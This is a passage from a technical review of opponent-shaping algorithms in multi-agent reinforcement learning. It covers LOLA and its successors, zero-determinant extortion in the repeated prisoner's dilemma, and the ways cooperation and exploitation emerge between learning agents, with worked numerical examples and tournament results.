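A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next step by assuming that the co-player is an independent learner, so when two LOLA agents train together, both predictions are wrong. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) constructed a game in which these errors do visible harm. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push with forces x and y. Rider 1 loses (x + y)² − 2x and rider 2 loses (x + y)² − 2y, so both want the forces to balance, but each would rather push forwards.

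In the tandem game, independent learners settle where the two riders' efforts, x and y, add up to 1, with an average loss of 0. A LOLA rider pushes harder because it predicts that the other will learn to ease off. When both riders use LOLA, neither eases off, and with a step size of 0.1 they settle at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

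Their remedy, SOS (stable opponent shaping), builds on an older method, LookAhead, which anticipates the co-player's step without trying to influence it. Compared with LOLA, LookAhead keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped and leaves out the shaping term. It settles reliably but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. SOS adds the shaping term back, multiplied by a factor p between 0 and 1. When shaping conflicts with LookAhead's direction, SOS lowers p enough that the overall step doesn't reverse that direction. It also shrinks p towards 0 near points where every agent's own gradient vanishes. SOS reached an average loss of 0 on the tandem game and learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did. Letcher and colleagues also proved that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to stable points if it starts near them, though a stable outcome can still be bad for everyone.

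SOS limits the damage from the false prediction but does not correct it. One correction is to assume that the co-player also uses LOLA, but the co-player should then assume the same of the agent, and so on without end. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed that this series can fail to converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the main part of the predicted step doubles with each further level of reasoning. COLA avoids the series by training two neural networks to output the agents' learning steps, until each step is the right response to the other.

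Willi and colleagues proved that consistent predictions do not cure the arrogance, as many had expected they would, because agents that predict each other correctly can still miss the tandem's stable points. COLA did make learning converge over a wider range of step sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, every algorithm they compared ended in mutual defection when the assumed step size was 0.03. At 1.0, COLA found a noisy version of tit-for-tat with close to the best total payoff. The worked example above has a similar threshold, since the added term, 9a, exceeds the loss of 0.75 only if a is above 1/12. An agent that expects its co-player to learn slowly sees too little benefit in influencing it.

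### Identical policies with different parameters

LOLA's step also depends on how the program represents a policy, even when the behaviour is identical. The repeated game above used k and y as parameters. Neural networks usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the program converts to a probability p. At a probability of 0.5, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by a quarter as much, so the plain gradient becomes −0.75/4, or about −0.19. The added term contains three such conversions, so it becomes 0.1 × (3/4) × (3/16), or about 0.01. The total is now negative and reciprocity shrinks, although the game, the policies and the value of a are unchanged. Reciprocity would grow only if a exceeded 4/3.

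Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that when two different sets of weights in a neural network produce the same policy, a single LOLA update can lead to two very different policies. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection in the same game where it had learned tit-for-tat using a table of probabilities. The problem is worse when an agent has to infer its co-player's policy from observed moves, because it cannot tell from them which of many equivalent sets of weights the co-player uses.

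POLA, an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. The agent looks for a new policy that gets a high return after the co-player responds, with a penalty for the distance between its new and old action probabilities. It assumes that the co-player updates in the same way. In the ideal version, equivalent policies always lead to equivalent updates. Computing that version exactly is usually impractical, so the researchers approximated it with many small gradient steps. Agents trained with these approximations learned reciprocity more reliably than agents trained with LOLA.

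### Looking further ahead

All these methods look ahead only one or a few learning steps, and LOLA, SOS and COLA need access to the co-player's parameters and learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions by treating the co-player's whole course of learning as a game, called the meta-game. In each move of the meta-game, the shaper chooses its policy for the next episode. The two agents then play the episode, the co-player learns from it by whatever method it uses, and the shaper receives its own return from the episode as a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the shaper, a network called M-FOS, to play the meta-game well over, say, 100 of the co-player's updates without differentiating through them.

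In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned to extort independent learners and to exploit LOLA. To get cooperation, Lu and colleagues used a different training schedule, in which M-FOS first met only independent learners and then met another M-FOS agent with gradually increasing probability. Under that schedule, the two M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate.

The simplest version of M-FOS takes both players' policies as input, which is feasible when each policy is five probabilities but not when it is a large network. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the approach into SHAPER, a network whose memory carries information within and across episodes. SHAPER handled matrix games 100 times longer than those in earlier tests, but only with evolutionary training, which tries random variations of the network and favours the better ones. The paper also describes the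 Coin Game as inadequate for testing whether an agent shapes its co-player over long interactions, which weakens the many earlier results that relied on it.

### Shaping through the co-player's values

*LOQA* (2024) requires less computation because it avoids simulating the co-player's parameter updates. It assumes that the co-player chooses actions with higher Q-values more often. Those values depend on how the agent will respond, so the agent can make some of the co-player's actions more attractive by changing its own policy. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduces this idea to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient learning.

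Their formula uses advantages. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for that situation, and an ordinary learner makes actions with positive advantage more probable. Let A₁(t) be the agent's advantage at step t, A₂(t) the co-player's, and d the discount factor. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

A₁(t) + βd × [sum over earlier steps k of dᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] × A₂(t).

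The bracket records whether the interaction has recently gone well for the agent, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The formula favours actions that are good for the co-player when the bracket is positive, and actions that are bad for the co-player when it is negative. For example, cooperating now might have an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the co-player, with βd equal to 0.5. After a good history with a bracket of 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and the agent learns to cooperate. After a bad history with a bracket of −2, the modified advantage is −1.5, and the agent learns to defect.

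The formula includes the past because the agent benefits when the co-player repeats actions that turned out well for the agent. The agent cannot change what the co-player has already received for those actions, but it can make them more valuable to the co-player by treating it well afterwards. Duque and colleagues proved that the shaping terms in LOLA and LOQA contain the same kind of product, though the proof for LOLA requires a restrictive assumption about the policy's parameters. They also proved that their added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from the equilibrium, as LOLA does in the tandem game.

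Advantage Alignment agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested them in Commons Harvest, where seven agents each see only part of a map and apples stop growing back if the agents pick every apple in a patch. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an exploiter trained for a long time, five copies of their best agent averaged 1.63 alongside two exploiters. No comparison method averaged above 0.94. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the method to investment and gives the formula for more than two agents, which sums the product over all co-players.

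The results in the prisoner's dilemma have not held up well in replication. For *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues reproduced LOQA's published policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code. They had to rebuild Advantage Alignment for this game because the original code was not public, and none of six runs matched the published result. The reconstruction may be at fault, but Advantage Alignment, the simplest shaping formula, still lacks independent confirmation in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest game.

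### DUOS, a learning rule found by training

Researchers derived LOLA, POLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to serve as the learning rule, which they call DUOS (discovered update rule for opponent shaping). In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent using DUOS plays a 20-round match with a memory-one policy. The rule then receives a summary of the match: how often each situation arose, how often the co-player cooperated in it, the agent's cooperation probability and its average reward. It also receives the agent's payoff table and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. After training, the rule stays fixed and has no access to the co-player's policy, parameters, rewards or learning method.

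Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches, starting from a random policy. They added random noise to the rule's outputs and ran four lifetimes with the same starting policies and co-player. They made a change more likely if the returns that followed it beat the average of the other three lifetimes. This method avoids differentiating through either agent's learning.

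In the first stage of training, self-play and independent learners each had 40% of the weight, while agents that almost always cooperated and agents that almost always defected had 10% each. Each of the six later rounds began by training a new exploiter to earn as much as possible against the current rule. The exploiters could see DUOS's policy before each match. The rule then trained on a mix of 30% self-play, 25% independent learners, 30% exploiters and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

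In self-play, training credited both agents with the average of their returns. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation then earns each agent 3 and one-sided exploitation earns each 2.5, so an agent gains nothing by exploiting its copy. Lee and colleagues point out that when both agents run the same rule in a symmetric game, maximising this average is equivalent to maximising one agent's expected return. But averaging also gives the agents a shared interest that two agents with separate rules and separate rewards would not have. Cooperation between copies of DUOS is therefore weak evidence that purely selfish learners would learn to cooperate on their own.

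M-FOS provides a better test of that because its schedule trains two separately initialised learners, each on its own reward. When Lee and colleagues repeated that training, the pair averaged 2.99 a round, almost the full 3 for mutual cooperation. M-FOS could observe both players' policies, an advantage that DUOS lacks.

The tournament covered five games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the Coin Game, these were:

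- matching pennies, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses;
- Chicken, in which each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both get nothing if both go straight;
- Stag Hunt, in which two players who hunt a stag together earn the most, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing.

In the four games other than the Coin Game, each pair of methods played many lifetimes of 50 matches. A method's score was its average reward against the other entrants, not its margin over them, and excluded games against copies of itself. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

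DUOS came first of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, second of seven in matching pennies, third of seven in Chicken, fifth of seven in Stag Hunt and third of five in the Coin Game. With each game's scores rescaled so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst 0, DUOS averaged 0.815. Among the other methods tested in all five games, SHAPER averaged 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and the independent learner 0.391. These averages measure general success against varied opponents, not cooperation. Matching pennies, for instance, makes up a fifth of each average, though its players can't both gain by cooperating.

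The next table gives the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma for DUOS and four other shapers. The third column gives the same average without the games against the independent learner. The versions of LOLA and POLA in the tournament had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves.

| Method | Tournament score | Score without the independent learner | Reward against the independent learner | Independent learner's reward |
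|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.93 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 1.83 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.63 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 1.51 | 3.75 | 1.26 |

DUOS earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, much as tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its opponents. About half of DUOS's lead over LOLA came from exploiting the independent learner. All the scores are far below 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. M-FOS and SHAPER, for example, earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, close to the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. A method that can shape an independent learner will not necessarily cooperate with a different shaper.

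When DUOS played the independent learner, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. To test whether DUOS's final policy alone could explain this, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with that policy fixed from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the last match, so its earlier cooperation must have come from how DUOS's policy changed over time.

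The rewards also show that DUOS was not using a single fixed extortion strategy. In a long game, such a strategy keeps the two players' gains over mutual defection in a fixed proportion, so the extortioner can earn more than 1, the reward for mutual defection, only if its victim does too. But DUOS earned 3.96 while the learner earned 0.90. An independent learner treats every policy it meets as permanent, so DUOS can apparently keep luring it with the prospect of a reward and changing policy before the reward arrives.

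Copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Versions from separate training runs also cooperated, although they had all trained on the same mix of partners.

Results in two of the other games show limits to what DUOS learned. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER always pushed ahead and DUOS did not yield, so they mostly crashed, and DUOS earned about 0.1 a round against each. A version of DUOS trained on Chicken yielded to M-FOS and earned 0.98, but this made it much easier to exploit. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler form of the rule, which could only scale the steps of an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The scaling factors stayed close to 1, so DUOS learned like an independent learner, and its third place is not evidence that the method can shape co-players in larger games.

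The exploiter stage clearly helped only in matching pennies, where it cut the gain available to a newly trained exploiter from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, that gain fell from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be due to chance, and the tournament score barely changed.

### Cooperation or exploitation

The main objection to opponent shaping is that a method for making others cooperate can also make them cooperate for little in return. *Leading the Pack* (2023) notes that shaping methods do not always produce good outcomes for the group and can exploit co-players. LOLA's objective does not include the co-player's welfare, so in the worked example agent 1 becomes more reciprocal only because agent 2's cooperation is worth 3 to it.

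A newer method, introduced in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), is similarly neutral. It lets an agent shape what others believe in games where players have hidden roles. It doesn't explicitly reward deception or cooperation, so which of the two works better depends on the game.

The objection is right about what these methods can do, but how much they harm weaker learners varies greatly. In the original LOLA experiments, an independent learner averaged −1.54 when paired with a LOLA agent and −1.99 when paired with another independent learner. The LOLA agent gained more, averaging −1.28, but both were better off. In the table above, LOLA left the independent learner with 2.60, M-FOS left it with barely more than the 1 from mutual defection, and DUOS left it with less than that. In all five pairings, the two rewards added up to at least 4.8,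 compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. Shaping therefore increased the total every time, but agents using the stronger methods kept nearly all of the increase.

Training partners matter as much as the training method. The M-FOS agent in the tournament had trained only against independent learners, and it scored near the bottom when it played a copy of itself. When training gradually introduced a second M-FOS agent, the same method reached almost full cooperation. Lee and colleagues suspect that training only against independent learners teaches SHAPER and M-FOS mainly to exploit. A designer who wants cooperative shapers therefore has to train them with partners that can also shape.

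Self-interest can also favour cooperation between shapers. Among the nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS earned the most against an independent learner. It also earned the most against DUOS itself, at 2.93 a round, compared with 2.76 for LOLA and 0.90 for the independent learner. If two designers who each wanted to maximise their own reward both chose DUOS, their agents would cooperate, and neither designer would gain by switching to another of the nine methods. Foerster and colleagues found a similar incentive in their smaller comparison, where an agent facing LOLA improved its average from −1.54 to −1.04 by adopting LOLA too. This incentive does not protect a learner that cannot switch, and a stronger method outside the comparison could remove it.

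*Leading the Pack* reports that having more players makes the dynamics less stable and cooperation harder to achieve. Commons Harvest is an encouraging exception, but it is only one environment, and the score came from the best of ten training runs.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) shows that when there is one shaper among independent learners, shaping is an ordinary problem of maximising one agent's reward, and exploitation is an unsurprising solution. When two shapers meet, each has the same incentive to exploit the other, so their cooperation needs a separate explanation.

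## How mutual extortion turns into cooperation in mixed populations

Two agents that each learn to exploit the other can end up cooperating, and a result about extortion helps explain why. Press and Dyson found that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can dictate how the two divide the gains from cooperation, whatever strategy the other uses. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair division.

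### How one player can fix the division

Call the extorter X and the co-player Y. In Press and Dyson's example, X cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only X cooperated, 7/26 after only Y cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Let CC, CD, DC and DD stand for the share of rounds with each outcome, X's move first. X cooperates in a share CC + CD of the rounds. Sorting those same rounds by the outcome just before them gives (11/13)CC + (1/2)CD + (7/26)DC. In a long game the two counts agree, so subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 26 gives

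−4CC − 13CD + 7DC = 0.

Now measure each player's gain as the amount by which its average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. X's gain is 2CC − CD + 4DC, and Y's is 2CC + 4CD − DC. Subtracting three times Y's gain from X's leaves −4CC − 13CD + 7DC, which is zero. Therefore

X's score − 1 = 3 × (Y's score − 1).

This derivation does not depend on Y's strategy. Y can change the total to be divided, but X always gets three times Y's share, so the extortion factor is 3.

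| Y cooperates in | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of the rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Every round | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against a full cooperator, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. Y earns far less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but it would earn even less with any strategy other than full cooperation.

Even a Y that always defects has a reason to change. Cooperating once after mutual defection lowers its payoff by 1. X responds with cooperation with probability 7/26, and then keeps cooperating with probability 1/2 each round while Y defects. Y therefore receives 5 instead of 1 for an average of 7/13 of a round, a gain of about 2.15. The net gain is about 1.15, so a learner that follows its own reward starts to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extorter with a factor of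 5. All of them reached full cooperation, with payoffs of 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the learner, though Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens.

They derived the relation between the scores by setting a determinant to zero, and called the strategies that enforce such relations zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat is one of them, with a factor of 1. Others let X set Y's score to any value between 1 and 3, but X cannot set its own score this way. A longer memory does not help Y, because for any strategy Y uses, some memory-one strategy earns the same score against X.

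As the extorter, X, raises its extortion factor, its best score approaches 13/3, but Y's gain from cooperating approaches zero. If Y believes that X might change its strategy in response, Y can refuse by defecting, lowering both scores to get a better division. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. An independent learner never refuses in this way, because it treats X's strategy as fixed.

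### What happens when two extorters meet

Suppose that both players use the strategy above. Each one's gain must then be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both end up defecting and score 1 each. But each is in Y's position as well as X's. If one of them raises its probability of cooperating after mutual defection from 0 to a small number e, its own score rises by about 3.25e and the co-player's by 9.75e. A learner therefore makes this concession even though the co-player gains three times as much, and the co-player has the same reason to concede.

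In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues used these pressures to explain how cooperation emerges, in three steps:

1. An agent that trains against independent learners learns to extort them.
2. Two agents that have learned extortion push each other towards cooperation.
3. A population that contains both independent learners and learning-aware agents supplies both pressures at once.

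Tests of these steps used memory-one agents whose gradients can be computed exactly, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A learning-aware agent that started from pure defection still learned to extort independent learners, and the strategies it learned fitted Press and Dyson's formula much better than random strategies did. When two of these extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative. This explains why M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when other M-FOS agents gradually joined their training.

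Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other in mixed populations, which also included independent learners. Without independent learners, they could not escape mutual defection. A learning-aware agent can learn to shape its co-player's learning only if the co-player learns during the games it observes. Another learning-aware agent keeps the same policy throughout those games, so the first agent's gradient reduces to that of an independent learner. A population of only learning-aware agents is therefore in effect a population of independent learners, and it defects for the same reasons.

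Adding independent learners also means that universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that always defects can gain by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its co-player cooperated, because this teaches an independent learner that cooperation brings rewards. In runs that started at about 1% cooperation, agents soon learned to do this. Full cooperation took longer because shaping gave them no reason to cooperate in the opening round. Games between learning-aware agents provided that reason once both players had begun to reciprocate. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in this population either, since an agent can shape independent learners faster by departing from it. The agents that did so still cooperated fully with each other.

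The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. LOLA simulates a learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is itself trying to extort, but after 20 steps it has learned to give in to extortion. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by training a new independent learner against a fixed policy learned with 20-step lookahead, and the fixed policy extorted the new learner. Adding the independent learner's ordinary gradient to the 20-step update supplied the missing pressure and raised the LOLA agents' rewards.

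### COALA-PG, a way to learn shaping from experience

Exact gradients require a formula for the returns and access to the co-player's parameters, which agents in larger games do not have. Meulemans and colleagues therefore derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which needs only sampled games. An independent learner plays a batch of games in parallel, updates its policy on the whole batch, and then starts the next. The learning-aware agent plays against it for many batches and updates its own network only after the last one. It keeps a memory of earlier games, which give evidence of how the learner's policy has changed.

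An action affects the rest of the game in which the agent takes it. Through the learner's update, it also affects all B games in every later batch. COALA-PG therefore weights each action by

(1/B) × [reward in the rest of this game + reward in all B games of every later batch].

For example, suppose B is 16 and cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current game by 1 but makes the learner slightly more cooperative, which adds 0.1 to the agent's later reward in each of the 16 parallel games. The bracket changes by −1 + 1.6 = +0.6, so the agent learns to cooperate. If the rule counted later reward only from the same parallel game, the change would be −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and the agent would learn to defect. The published M-FOS code has a similar imbalance because it averages the later rewards over the batch but counts the current game's reward in full.

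LOLA differentiates through the co-player's update, which produces second derivatives. COALA-PG instead treats that update as part of the environment. The agent tries different actions, and any effect on the co-player's learning shows up in the rewards of later games. It needs only the derivatives of its own action probabilities. LOLA's derivatives provide more detailed information when its model of the co-player is accurate, but they can be misleading when the model is inaccurate.

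In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each game lasted 10 rounds and the independent learners went through 20 batches. Three quarters of a learning-aware agent's opponents were independent learners, and the agent was not told which kind it faced. Over five runs, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the independent learners, coaxing them into cooperating in early games and exploiting them in later ones. Agents with the same network ended up defecting when they trained with the M-FOS rule or with the rule that ignores the parallel games. COALA-PG agents also defected when the population contained no independent learners. But when a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained with each other as well as with independent learners, they averaged a payoff of about 0.85 each, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

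The harder test was CleanUp-lite, in which two agents share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and each dirty cell makes new apples less likely, until none grow once three cells are dirty. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better if the other cleans. An agent can also zap the other, which usually freezes the target for five steps.

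COALA-PG agents zapped each other less, divided the cleaning more evenly and earned more than agents trained with the comparison methods. When COALA-PG agents trained only against independent learners, they got the learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners still earned more alongside them than alongside agents trained with the comparison methods. In the mixed population, the independent learners began as copies of the learning-aware agents, because beginners would have learned too slowly. The cooperative result therefore depends on partners that already play well.

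### In-context learners in place of independent learners

COALA-PG still needs a designer to set up two kinds of agent, one that updates its weights often and one that updates them rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one kind is enough. Their agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game. These networks can adapt during a game without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Each agent behaves much like an independent learner within a game, and training then changes its weights between games in ways that can exploit how its co-player adapts within a game.

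Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one strategy. Weis and colleagues drew each random strategy's five probabilities of cooperating, including the one for the opening move, uniformly between 0 and 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The agents had to work out from their co-player's moves which kind of co-player they had.

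At these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. In a long game, this benefits the player only if it raises the co-player's chance of cooperating next by more than 50 percentage points. Among random strategies that respond only to the agent's last move, one in eight responds this strongly. Defection is therefore the best reply to most of these strategies, but an agent scores higher if it can identify the exceptions.

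The researchers used two training algorithms. The first, A2C (advantage actor-critic), is a standard form of independent learning. The second, which they introduced, is Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict everything in a game: its own actions, its observations, which include the co-player's moves, and its rewards. To choose an action, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, and averages the simulated rewards into a value Q. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to

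(the network's predicted probability of that action) × exp(βQ),

where β sets how strongly the simulated rewards influence the choice. The agent plays a batch of games in this way, retrains the network on all the games so far, and repeats the cycle 30 times. Before the first cycle, the network trains on 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies.

Over 10 random seeds, both A2C and PPI agents came to cooperate with other learning agents, although neither algorithm contains a term for the co-player's learning. Early in training, agents of both types tried to extort each other in the first rounds of a game and cooperated more as the game went on. They mostly defected once they had identified a co-player as having a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

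To find out what produced the cooperation, Weis and colleagues trained PPI agents in separate stages:

- **Best response.** An agent that trained only against random memory-one strategies learned to identify the strategy it faced and switch to the best reply within the game.
- **Extortability.** They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
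- **Mutual extortion.** They then trained two such extorters against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change from one game to the next.

The same stages gave less tidy results with A2C. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 a round, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extorter and 1 for mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter's reward rose and fell irregularly during the game, which Weis and colleagues take as a sign that it had found a complex trick against that particular opponent. When two A2C extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they fell back into mutual defection.

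The two extorters trained only with each other, whereas the A2C agents in the full experiment kept meeting random strategies and settled on cooperation. Weis and colleagues attribute the extorters' relapse to unstable training. It would also fit the view that agents must keep meeting varied partners to keep adapting within the game, which may help sustain cooperation. No experiment tested this by removing the random strategies after cooperation had emerged.

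### Why knowing the partner's identity leads to defection

Two further experiments each changed one part of the full set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In the first, agents trained only with another learning agent and not with random strategies. For PPI, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so the A2C result is the cleaner test. In the second, the random strategies stayed, but at the start of the game each agent saw its co-player's probabilities if the co-player was a memory-one strategy, or a row of zeros if it was a learning agent.

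The extra information destroys cooperation because it lets an agent learn separate behaviour for each kind of partner. Against a memory-one strategy, the agent can use the information to choose the best reply without testing how the co-player responds. Zeros identify the co-player as another learning agent, so the agent's behaviour after seeing them is trained only in games between learning agents. Those games are the same as in the experiment without random strategies. Neither agent has learned to adapt to the other, so neither gains by rewarding the other's cooperation, and both learn to defect.

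An agent that is not told what type of co-player it faces cannot know in the first rounds whether it is playing a learning agent or a fixed strategy that might reciprocate. It therefore has to test every co-player and adapt to the response. This adaptiveness leaves it open to extortion, but it also gives other learners a reason to reward its cooperation.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on in-context learning, but the experiment changed two things. It told the agent which kind of partner it faced, and it removed the need to work out a fixed strategy from the partner's moves. An agent told only whether its partner was a learner or a fixed strategy would still have to learn in context to do well against the fixed strategies. If such agents also defected, cooperation would depend on uncertainty about the partner as well as the ability to learn in context.

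The difference matters for more capable agents, which might recognise another learner from a few moves without any label. The small networks in this study could already tell unresponsive strategies from responsive ones. If larger networks learned to detect other learners by some quirk unrelated to reciprocity, they might behave as if they had been given the label. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) suggests that recognition may not give a lasting advantage, because opposing strategies evolve to counteract it, but nobody has tested this with sequence models. Knowing a partner's identity may also have a different effect when agents can choose partners (see the section on partner choice).

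### Stability and fairness

Extortion can help cooperation emerge even if it does not last. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) studied populations in which strategies spread when they score well. Extorters failed except in very small populations, because an extorter beats its partner but does badly against other extorters. Selection replaced them with generous strategies, which extorters could not displace. This agrees with the simulations by Meulemans and colleagues, in which extorters become cooperators when they meet each other. The two processes differ, however, because selection changes how common each strategy is, whereas gradient learning changes a single agent's strategy.

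Weis and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, PPI has equilibria where an agent's predictions fit the games that its own policy produces, but the proof does not guarantee that these equilibria are cooperative. An agent can perfectly predict the games it plays and still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes. It might keep cooperating because it wrongly expects severe retaliation for defection, in which case trying defection once could end the cooperation. Or it might keep defecting because it wrongly expects that its co-player would not respond to cooperation.

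Another possible weakness is that every game lasts 100 rounds. If the agents could count the rounds, they could learn to defect in the last one, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as in any game with a known end. Weis and colleagues fixed the length to keep the computation manageable, and argue that networks as small as theirs behave as if the game had no end. This might not hold for larger networks.

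Two equally capable extorters have no lasting advantage over each other, and in these experiments they cooperated roughly equally. But the COALA-PG agents that cooperated with each other still extorted independent learners. The training encouraged this because three quarters of their opponents were learners they could exploit. A designer who uses a mixed population to make capable agents cooperate with each other also trains them to take advantage of less capable ones.

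People don't always accept extortion as readily as an independent learner does. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues found that people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, which made generosity more profitable. A later version of the 2015 study, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reports, however, that when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, they eventually cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up with higher payoffs than they would have received from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's argument about refusal, since punishing an opponent makes sense only if the opponent might change, so an extorter is in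 the strongest position when its co-players know that it won't.

The agents in these studies always played in pairs and could not leave an exploitative partner. With many players, according to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, one player has very limited control over the others. An agent that rewards one co-player for cooperating may also reward several defectors, and each learner's policy then depends less on any single agent's actions. The three-step account requires an agent to noticeably affect what its co-player learns, and neither Meulemans and colleagues nor Weis and colleagues tested whether that effect is still strong enough in a larger group. Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied behaviour, but their evidence comes from small networks in the repeated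 prisoner's dilemma.

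## Changing what agents are rewarded for

A designer can change agents' rewards so that even an independent learner gets more reward by cooperating. Opponent shaping and mixed populations, by contrast, don't change the game's payoffs. An intrinsic reward is a term added to the game's payoff, either set by the designer or learned by the agent.

### Sharing in the co-player's payoff

In the simplest scheme, each agent receives its own payoff plus w times the co-player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's rewards become:

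| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, so it becomes the better reply once w, the weight on the other agent's payoff, exceeds 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so w must exceed 2/3. Defection is therefore always better when w is below 1/4, and cooperation is always better when w is above 2/3. At w = 1 the dilemma disappears because both agents are rewarded with the total payoff.

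Between the two thresholds, each agent gets more reward by doing the opposite of the other. If w = 1/2 and the co-player cooperates with probability q, the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting is 1 − 1.5q. This is zero at q = 2/3, so two learners that both cooperate two thirds of the time have no reason to change. But if one cooperates slightly more, the other gains by cooperating less, which gives the first a reason to cooperate even more. In the end one always cooperates and earns 0 in the game, while the other exploits it by always defecting and earns 5, even though both were designed to be equally generous.

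Assuming that one designer can set every agent's reward removes much of the problem. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that such schemes need a central authority that can force agents to be prosocial. If the agents have separate owners, the choice of w is itself a dilemma. Suppose each owner cares only about what its agent earns in the game, and can make the agent selfish (w = 0) or generous (w = 1). Two generous agents earn 3 each, and two selfish agents earn 1 each. When a selfish agent meets a generous one, the selfish agent earns 5 and the generous one earns 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so each owner should choose w = 0.

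### Penalties for being ahead or behind

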